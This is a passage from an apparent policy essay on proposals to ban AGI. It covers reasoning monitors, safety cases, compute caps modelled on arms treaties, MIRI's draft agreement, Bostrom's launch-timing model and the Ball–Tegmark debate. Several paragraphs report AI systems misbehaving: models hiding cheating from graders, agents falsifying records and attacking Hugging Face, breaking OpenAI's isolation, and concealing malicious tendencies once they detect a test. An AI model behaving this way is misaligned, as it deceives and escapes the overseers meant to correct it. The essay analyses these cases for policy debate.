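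Developers can destroy this evidence by accident. If they penalised a model whenever its written reasoning looked bad, it might learn to leave out the incriminating parts and keep cheating. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also recommends keeping records in storage that nobody can edit, a sensible precaution after the Hugging Face agents falsified some of their records.

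OpenAI finds that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* gives this as the reason the company thinks the first shared threshold should concentrate on monitoring. If the trend continues, developers will have the least insight into the models they most need to understand. Better tools could offset this, but developers would have to improve them faster than they improve the models.

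### Safety cases

A safety case is a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that the aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases, and recommend them for AI. A safety case doesn't have to explain how the system works. Its writer could instead argue that the model is well-behaved, that it couldn't do much harm if it tried, or that monitors would stop it in time.

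OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. This is close to what campaigners want, since it puts the burden of proof on the developer before the system is finished. OpenAI had done something similar in August, when it held back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to assess how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

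But OpenAI sets itself a lower standard than campaigners would. It calls a true safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the earlier training on text or the later use of the model. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. They all work for the company that wants to train the model. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubted the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

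By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It said these relied heavily on isolating models during research, with no live internet access, because it couldn't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. A developer can isolate a model without fully understanding it, and this can be perfectly adequate, but it depends on the isolation holding, and OpenAI's had failed in July. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in AI alignment researchers' work on safety cases so far, so a government that required a safety case now would not have a mature method to use.

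### Aspirin, dictation software and the pass mark

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. If doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing how it works, it seems unfair to require AI developers to know how their systems work.

The reply is that drug trials put a bound on how common a drug's side effects are. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one in a thousand. This inference holds only if future patients resemble those in the trial and the drug acts the same way outside the trial as inside it. The second condition might not hold for an AI system, which, unlike a drug, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

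Some AI models can apparently tell when they are being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's internal state while they were testing its behaviour. When they removed the representations of these words, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. A tester who looked only at the original answers would have thought the model safer than it was.

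The other condition can also fail, because people may deliberately look for the cases that a test missed. Russell's research group beat Go programs far stronger than any human player by using an odd but legal style of play that wouldn't trouble a human opponent. An average player could beat the programs this way, but millions of ordinary games would never have revealed the weakness.

The aspirin objection works against a law that requires a full explanation, but not against one that requires trustworthy limits. It also suggests a more modest requirement, that developers understand their models well enough to show that test results don't depend on the models recognising the test. Researchers can begin to do this by removing the recognition, as Gurnee and colleagues did, although a model might recognise a test in a way the lens can't detect.

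Another objection is that the test would ban harmless programs. The networks that turn speech into text or recognise objects in photographs are also opaque, and a law that required developers to explain their systems would prohibit them along with GPT-6 Astra. Turner avoids this by restricting only powerful models. The scope of the ban would then depend largely on the word "powerful", and legislators would have the same difficulties defining it as they would defining AGI.

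A law about limits does better here. Dictation software can mishear a sentence, but it can only produce text, so its maker can say quite a lot about the worst it could do. Some narrow networks can do harm, though. Russell cites a drug-discovery system that its makers used to look for poisons. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. A law about limits could cover that system and exempt dictation software, provided it took into account what people might do with a system's output.

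The objection that nobody has set a pass mark is harder to answer. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures from any one cause to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate the rate from decades of data on failing parts. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a model will try to escape, or a way to calculate one. A law that demanded a complete explanation would amount to a ban on modern AI, because every large network would fail, while one that accepted any plausible report would let every company pass. OpenAI's November proposal doesn't settle the matter, because, as InfoCom notes, it leaves open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

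Advocates can reply that if there is no standard for how well developers must understand their systems, that is for the developers to solve, much as Torres can say about the inspection of AI companies. This reply works for a temporary halt on the most capable models, but a permanent law needs a standard that courts can apply, and developers should be able to tell when they have met it.

### What would pass

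GPT-6 Astra would fail under all three meanings of "understand". Nobody can fully explain how it works, OpenAI evidently couldn't predict how its successor would behave, and the company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Advocates of a ban would get the result they want, for a reason much closer to their real concern than Astra's ability to pass as human.

The retailer's chatbot is as opaque as the general-purpose model it runs on, so a law that required an explanation would prohibit it. If the law required limits instead, the retailer might be able to comply. It could use ordinary software to refuse any refund above £50, and block the chatbot from every system except orders and deliveries. The chatbot might still say something rude or untrue, but it couldn't empty the company's bank account. The supplier of the underlying model would find it much harder to comply,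 because it can't know what every customer will connect the model to.

AlphaFold's makers can't fully explain how it predicts a protein's shape, but it only produces predicted structures, and people decide how to use them. A legislature that wants to keep scientific tools like this should require limits on what a system can do rather than a full explanation of how it works, because AlphaFold would probably meet the first requirement but would fail the second.

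The secret start-up would not file forecasts or a safety case, just as it would not ask for the permission that Hoel's rule requires. It might also use too little computing power to reach any threshold for "powerful" models. If its founders instead came forward with a new design and a proof that people could always shut it down, a claims test would still prohibit their work because they are trying to build AGI. An understanding test would allow it, and so would Russell, who hopes that researchers will eventually build AI that is provably safe.

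## Banning the ingredients, as arms treaties do

A government could also restrict what developers need to build AGI, regardless of what they say about AGI or how well they understand it. Such a rule targets precursors, the measurable ingredients or abilities that come before the thing people fear. Computing power is the obvious precursor for AI. Supporters of this approach often cite arms control as a case where countries agreed on kilograms and ranges instead of arguing about intentions, but that account is only about half right.

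### What "manufacture" means

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. Under Article II, every other member promises "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" one.

The treaty doesn't define "manufacture". During the negotiations other countries asked the United States what the word covered, and in July 1968 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, gave the Senate the reply. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (updated September 2026) reprints it. Foster said that nobody could write a complete definition, but that facts showing an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype would count, and so would making parts that have no other use. Enriching and stockpiling uranium would not, provided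 they were part of a peaceful programme and inspectors could check them.

So two countries could run identical enrichment plants, and only the one that wanted a bomb would be breaking Article II. In *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), the physicist James Acton thought Foster's position was very clear but that peaceful intent was impossible to determine in practice.

American officials have tried to infer from outward signs whether a nuclear programme is meant for weapons. In *NPT Article IV*, a speech he gave as a State Department official, Ford (2005) listed undeclared facilities, front companies, forged paperwork, unusually heavy security, and a programme that makes little sense for electricity but a lot of sense for weapons. NTI's *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs* likewise argues that motive can be analysed from facts. Prosecutors infer intent in much the same way, but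 a court decides whether they are right, and the NPT has no such court.

The dispute over Iran shows how hard it is to judge a treaty violation by intent. In 2005 the State Department concluded from "the totality of the facts" that Iran was trying to manufacture nuclear weapons, in breach of Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some experts did not accept that a country's apparent intentions could settle the question. Two years later American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. More than twenty years after the accusation, the Congressional Research Service still calls it unclear whether Iran has violated the treaty, which has no procedure for deciding.

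Iran had also failed to declare imported uranium, centrifuge tests and the separation of some plutonium. These failures breached its inspection agreement, and inspectors could establish them without knowing what Iran wanted. Although the accusation about Iran's purpose was more serious, the missing declarations led the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to find Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and the UN Security Council to impose sanctions the following year.

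### What inspectors count

IAEA inspectors use a measure called a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency uses these figures to decide how large a discrepancy it must be able to detect, not to limit how much a country may hold. Japan has tonnes of plutonium and is breaking no rule, because inspectors can account for it.

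Inspectors have much less power over work that involves no nuclear material. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr, 2009), an earlier edition of the same congressional report, quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, saying that the agency had no mandate to look for "every computer study on weaponization". This matters for proposals to model AI inspections on nuclear ones, because so much AI research consists of computer studies.

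Other treaties set hard limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites several as precedents for the limits it proposes. In 1922 the naval powers capped the displacement of warships and had to scrap dozens of large ones. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban had limited it to tests they could check for. They left out underground tests, which were hard to detect, even though a bomb tested underground is no less dangerous.

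Counting also depends on inspectors having access. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the IAEA stopped most of its inspections there. By June it could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

### Poisons and germs

The chemical and biological weapons treaties rely more openly on intended purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics, so banning the substance itself would have closed much of an industry. The criterion also covers poisons invented after the treaty was written.

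The convention also lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Factories that handle more than a set amount have to declare it, and inspectors may visit them. An inspector who finds forty tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient at a company that makes ballpoint ink can see that the quantity doesn't fit the company's explanation, without knowing what the director intends.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule based on purpose, but it has no inspectorate and does not require countries to declare quantities. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A limit in grams would have helped little because germs multiply, but nobody had any other way to check compliance.

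Arms treaties use purpose mainly to define what is forbidden, and rely on measurable things to decide where to look and when to act. An AGI ban could follow these treaties in defining the forbidden work by its purpose. But the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which relied on purpose and had no inspectors, on an enormous scale.

### Fewer holders or none

The NPT bars more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, while the chemical and biological weapons treaties ban those weapons for everyone. According to Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Charles de Gaulle complained that the NPT would merely strengthen the great powers' monopolies, though France eventually joined. In 1968, a delegate at the United Nations called non-proliferation "non-armament" and said it disarmed only countries that were already disarmed.

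Supporters of arms control for AI disagree about which kind to copy. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the ten-domain definition of AGI, proposed non-proliferation in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They would keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. They would restrict technologies that would let a small group cause a catastrophe, such as a model that can design a pathogen, while letting those that help defenders more than attackers spread freely. The leading powers would keep their AI programmes. The three rejected a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it.

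Limiting the number of builders to two or three makes sense if the main danger is who has the AI, but it doesn't help much if the main danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most people still consider the treaty a success because many more countries could have done so. Even one uncontrolled superintelligence might be too many, so people who accept the second premise of the case for a ban need a prohibition that also covers the leading powers.

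### Hernandez's objection to banning an outcome

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works with the European Union's AI Act, argued in 2025 that many calls for an AGI ban couldn't work as law because they define AGI by its result. A statute might forbid any AI that could cause human extinction, for example. But regulators have to act before the harm, when nobody can yet establish that a system causes extinction. Companies would also interpret the law in ways that let them carry on, and would treat any fines as a business expense, as they do with tax rules. Governments can tolerate a tax that people partly avoid, but she thought an AGI ban that was "80% avoided" would be useless.

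She concluded that a ban has to name precursors, as nuclear agreements do. Her examples from arms control were a ban on all nuclear test explosions and thresholds for plutonium (8 kg), highly enriched uranium (25 kg) and missiles (able to carry 500 kg for 300 km). For AI she suggested, only as illustrations, the abilities to copy itself, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive people systematically.

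Her examples are weaker than they look. The plutonium and uranium figures are the IAEA's detection goals, the missile figures come from voluntary export guidelines, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. Her conclusion still stands, because Iran's case supports it better than these examples do.

One reply was that serious proposals already name precursors. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, would restrict ownership of more than eight top-end AI chips. Hernandez agreed that her claim had been too broad and said she had meant campaigners, who often can't tell legislators exactly what they want to prohibit. Another reply was that a slogan doesn't need the precision of a statute. Americans campaigned for an "assault weapons ban", and the resulting 1994 law listed models, features and magazines of more than ten rounds.

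But another person used the same law as a warning. He argued that many of its features were close to cosmetic and that it left powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles on sale, so legislators got a precise rule that did little to reduce gun deaths. This seems to me the better lesson, because a precursor has to be both measurable and something the danger depends on.

Hernandez's own suggestions for AI are closely tied to danger but hard to check before a model is trained. A regulator can find out whether a model deceives people only by testing the finished model, which may detect that it is being tested. Before training starts, an inspector can find out how much computing power a developer plans to use, but computing power is less closely tied to danger.

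### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The fullest attempt to write a ban of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead the agreement and be bound by it. It would last until researchers had, among other things, a many-year record of solving alignment problems.

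The agreement defines superintelligence in just the way Hernandez objects to, as an AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". But inspectors would never have to apply that definition or prove intent, because under the next clause anyone who exceeds the agreement's numerical limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence. This assumption is probably fair between governments, since a government can apply for authorisation. A criminal court should be much more reluctant to convict an engineer on the same assumption, because a company might exceed the limit while training a weather model.

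The limits count FLOP, the arithmetic operations that a computer performs during training:

| Training run | Limit | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| New model | $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New model | below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |

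The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The drafters deliberately set it below the frontier, partly because better algorithms could make models more capable without more compute.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. The figure of 16 follows from how long training takes. If a developer has $n$ chips that each perform $r$ operations per second at best, and keeps them busy for a fraction $u$ of the time, then a training run of $C$ operations takes

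$$t = \frac{C}{n\,r\,u}$$

An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ low-precision operations per second. Sixteen of them, running at half that rate, would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. A hobbyist could therefore own a legal cluster without posing much of a threat.

The drafters think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power use, and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

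Inspectors would also need to check what the chips were doing, because the agreement lets people keep using existing AI. Cameras, power meters and site visits would help. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables. Round-the-clock supervision of private buildings already has precedents. The IAEA watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the American government stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

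The rule for surprise inspections looks like a mistake because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus, and those two countries would be the council's first members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Each superpower would still have its spies, satellites and routine inspections, but a country that found something suspicious would have no guaranteed way to look inside.

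### Why the drafters would restrict research

The agreement would also prohibit some research, including work on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of training across scattered small clusters, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so they think many of them could be tracked.

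They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their reason for doing it is that a cap on computing power wears out. They use an estimate from 2024 that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, a model trained with $C$ operations after $t$ years would be about as capable as one that would need

$$C_{\text{today}} = C \times 3^{t}$$

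operations with today's methods. After three years the factor is $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$. A developer who kept strictly to $10^{24}$ would then be building models that would now take $2.7 \times 10^{25}$, which is roughly what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4.

A regulator could respond by lowering the cap each year. To stay equally strict, the cap would have to fall to about $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ after three years, which 16 H100s could reach in 27 days. A little over four years after the start, it would fall below $10^{22}$, the level below which the agreement requires no checks. Regulators would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Lowering the cap would therefore delay the problem by only a few years, and the drafters are right that a long halt needs something more.

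The threefold figure is uncertain, though. The paper behind it put the halving time for the required operations between about 5 and 14 months, so over three years the requirement could fall by a factor of anywhere from 6 to almost 150. A cap on computing power would probably slow research by itself, since researchers find better algorithms by running large experiments. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone improved efficiency about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start.

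The research ban is therefore necessary to the plan, but it is the part least like nuclear inspection. Its inspectors would have to look almost entirely for computer studies, which ElBaradei's inspectors had no mandate to search for. The drafters say that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice. Their best precedent is in domestic law. Since 1946, the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Whether this rule is constitutional remains unsettled, and it has never applied to a field in which tens of thousands of people already know most of the information.

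### Higher caps, or a single builder

Aguirre's proposed cap on training, $10^{27}$ operations, is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, models trained at MIRI's limit would match today's $10^{27}$-operation models in a little over six years. The caps differ because Aguirre and MIRI have different goals as well as different estimates of the danger. Aguirre wants to keep improving powerful tools and stop short of superintelligence, while MIRI wants AI in general to stop getting more capable.

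Aguirre also caps how fast a system may run, at $10^{20}$ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the precision MIRI's draft uses to compare chips. MIRI's agreement has no equivalent. It is meant to halt training before anyone produces a model that is dangerous merely to run, because supervising every use of AI would be far more intrusive. Aguirre's speed cap is a useful backstop if the halt comes too late, but it would need a rule about copies, because a thousand agents could each stay well below the limit while working together, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

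In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a different arrangement, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. One secure international institution would develop advanced AI and share the benefits among its members, who would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This resembles a non-proliferation treaty that allows only one holder. It would remove the race between companies and give safety researchers advanced systems to study, but the moratorium would offer no protection if the consortium lost control of one of its own systems. The proposal also left the rules for enforcing the moratorium for others to work out. MIRI's drafters would consider a similar joint project only as a condition for lifting their halt.

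### How chips differ from uranium

The most obvious difference between AI chips and weapons-grade uranium is that the chips have ordinary uses. Power stations don't need weapons-grade uranium, but the chips that train a frontier model can also run a hospital's software. The chemical weapons treaty is probably a better comparison than the nuclear one, since phosgene and chips are both everyday industrial supplies that become alarming in certain amounts. That treaty has worked tolerably well without closing the chemical industry.

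A worse problem is that weights can be copied. A thief can make a thousand copies of a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas someone who steals 25 kg of uranium has only 25 kg, and the owner can see that it is missing. Counting is useless once weights have been stolen, and once they are public, the agreement can only try to stop people from training the model much further. This strengthens the case for controlling chips, which people still need to run the copies.

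Finally, nobody has found an equivalent of critical mass for AI, and there might not be a sharp threshold. Physics sets a fixed minimum amount of plutonium for a given bomb design, while the amount of computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability shrinks threefold each year. The 8 kg figure is partly a convention (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg), but it reflects a real threshold. MIRI's drafters say that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities and that their own numbers are guesses.

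I don't think a legislature should worry that a cap is somewhat arbitrary. Speed limits are guesses too, since no physical law makes 70 miles an hour dangerous. But a driver who goes slightly over the limit usually gets home, and officials can adjust the limit after looking at the accidents. If the third premise of the case for a ban is true, nobody could adjust an AI cap after the accident it was meant to prevent. That is a reason to set the cap low, though a low cap would also forbid many harmless models.

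### Where the caps would fall

MIRI's agreement would stop OpenAI from training a successor to GPT-6 Astra, without anyone having to decide whether either model was AGI. Astra could stay in use under supervision, with a limit on further training. The drafters were not very worried about existing models because those of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. Astra is a year newer, so that judgement needs rechecking. Under Aguirre's higher cap, whether a successor was legal would depend heavily on how much computing power OpenAI used to train it, so a more efficient one might be allowed.

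The retailer could keep its chatbot, which runs on an existing model, and could train it on its own refund policy without coming near a limit. It would have to do without the better model it might have expected next year, but that is a much smaller loss than giving up the chatbot, which some versions of the other tests would require.

AlphaFold would be easier to allow under caps on ingredients than under a claims test, because it is much smaller than a modern language model. MIRI's agreement also allows exemptions for scientific and medical systems that would exceed the caps. Officials would have to decide which projects qualified, and a developer of general models would have a strong incentive to describe its work as drug discovery.

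The secret start-up might never use even $10^{22}$ FLOP, so it would not break any cap. Only the research ban would make its founders' work illegal. To enforce that ban, an investigator would have to find them and then judge whether their work advanced general intelligence or only served a narrow purpose, such as scheduling meetings. Chip inspectors would have no reason to visit them, even if they found a method that needed a thousandth of the usual computing power and so became the most dangerous of the four.

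## The case against a ban

Even a ban that inspectors could enforce perfectly would have a cost, which is whatever good the forbidden AI would have done.

### Benefits forgone

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticised Sanders and Casar's bill on 3 September 2026, the day they announced it. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), he argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He calls AI's benefits "already tangible" and says many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development, and he expects China to keep building advanced AI whatever America does.

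Castro compares benefits that AI has already produced with harms it might cause later. But a ban on future systems would mostly take away future benefits, which are also predictions. He also calls the bill a "sweeping ban on future advances", although its pause on AI short of superintelligence would be temporary, according to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Castro's phrase is fairer if the bill's definition of superintelligence turns out to cover a lot of ordinary progress.

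People could still die because a ban delayed medical progress. If a more capable AI would have brought a cancer drug to market five years sooner, people would die in those five years whom the drug could have saved. Aguirre argues that narrow or closely supervised tools could provide almost all of the medical progress people hope for, but nobody knows whether he is right.

### Bostrom's heart patient

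In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long a delay would be justified, given the people who would die during it. He objects to comparing the building of superintelligence to Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because without superintelligence people will die anyway, as about 170,000 do every day.

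His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would then cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, a launch today raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

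But nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. While people wait, they have a constant yearly risk of dying, $m_0 = 1/40$, which falls to $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful launch. The risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$, and safety research reduces it by a fixed percentage of its current level each year. If $r$ is the continuous rate of that decline, the delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

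$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research reduces this risk by 10% a year. Then $r = -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, and

$$t^* \approx \frac{1}{0.105}\ln\left(\frac{0.5\times 0.130}{0.0243}\right) \approx 9.4\text{ years}$$

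By then the risk would be about 19%, and another year of research would reduce it by only about two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die, and about four fifths of them would otherwise have lived to see a successful launch. Waiting would stop at this point because the gain and the loss from another year would be about equal.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the best delay for many other combinations:

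| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

There is usually little point in waiting for research that barely reduces the risk, and research that reduces it quickly doesn't require a long wait.

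The model's constant death rate exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are far from old age. Using the real rate in the same formula raises the delay in the 50% example from 9.4 years to about 20. The 20-year figure is too high, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so the right figure is probably between the two.

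The best time to launch also depends on how much people value distant years. If research reduces a 50% risk by only 1% a year, launching now is best under the basic formula. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, launching now is best again, so someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing reasonable-looking numbers.

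A bigger objection is that Bostrom counts only people already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction is a far greater loss, and he argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asked what gamble would be rational for humanity and was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could qualify. Those risks are still large, but they are far below 97%.

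The heart patient also risks only his own life, while a launch would risk everyone's. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the ill have reason to want a launch sooner than the young do. He also says that his calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from an early launch than most of his students do.

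In a more elaborate version of the model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, they cut the risk by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, after which progress slows. If AGI were available immediately and had a 50% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. Bostrom therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it fully, which a ban on pursuing AGI would prevent. But his approach requires researchers to study AGI without losing control of it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them.

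He lists many ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly and dangerously when the pause ended. MIRI's draft agreement tries to prevent this by restricting both. A temporary halt could also become permanent, because whoever was in charge might always prefer to wait a little longer.

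Campaigners have a good reply within Bostrom's own framework. He says that if people were confident that medicine, without AGI, would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence. So if Aguirre is right about what AI tools can do, a long ban would lead to far fewer deaths than the basic model implies.

### Whether anyone can test a superintelligence without building it

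The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition once scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks this condition is self-defeating. He debated it with Max Tegmark in November 2025, and the host, Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball argued that researchers can only find out whether a superintelligence is safe by building at least large parts of it and testing them in a confined setting. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do this, so that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball fears tyranny more than losing to China. He imagines a state in which a few people control the decisive means of violence and most others have little power over their own lives.

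Tegmark replied, much as Russell had told the Senate, that AI companies should have to show their products are safe before selling them. Independent experts would weigh the benefits against the harms, as they do for new drugs, and reject a system that might overthrow the government or help terrorists make bioweapons. Nobody would need to define superintelligence, because the law would list unacceptable harms and leave companies to work out how to avoid them.

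Ball pointed out that this is licensing, not a ban, and he didn't think it would work either. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. A general-purpose AI has no comparable list of parts. Ball also expected the regulator to start blocking useful systems for other reasons. He wouldn't worry much about the result if the nine justices of the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but a board of unions and other interest groups might reject a harmless model because it threatened jobs.

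Tegmark could accept the narrow question, since he said he would be happy to start with one light requirement: a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the American government. This requirement addresses the worry about jobs better than the worry about evidence, because nobody yet knows how to make that case for a superintelligence.

Tegmark's two main comparisons also lead to different rules. Drug companies can make and test a drug before regulators approve it. A similar rule for AI would let several companies build and test a superintelligence, so there would be no authorised monopoly. But a superintelligence might escape during the tests, which is why advocates of a ban consider it essential to act earlier. Tegmark also compares AI to nuclear reactors. By his account, a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building.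 Reactor engineers understand reactors well enough to do this, but AI developers have no theory that would let them make a similar calculation.

Advocates of a conditional ban therefore face a difficult choice. If they let some group build a superintelligence to test it, they have to explain who would oversee that group. The MAGIC proposal would allow roughly the monopoly that Ball fears. If they let nobody build one, as in MIRI's draft, no group gains that power, but scientists would have to reach agreement using theory and experiments on weaker systems, which could take decades or never happen.

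Ball's argument about power also depends on what would happen without a ban. A company that won the race to superintelligence and kept control of it would have the same dangerous monopoly, and voters would have even less influence over the company than over a government project. But if several companies reached superintelligence at about the same time, a government monopoly might well be worse.

Shapira suspected that the two men disagreed mainly about the danger and asked each for the probability of catastrophe. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if regulation stayed as it was. Ball said 0.01%, but later wrote that he had made the number up because he doesn't take the concept seriously, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He expected any leading company that saw signs of such a danger to withhold the model and call the government. Tegmark answered that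 the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for Ball's view of how companies treat problems they notice, but little evidence about problems they miss.

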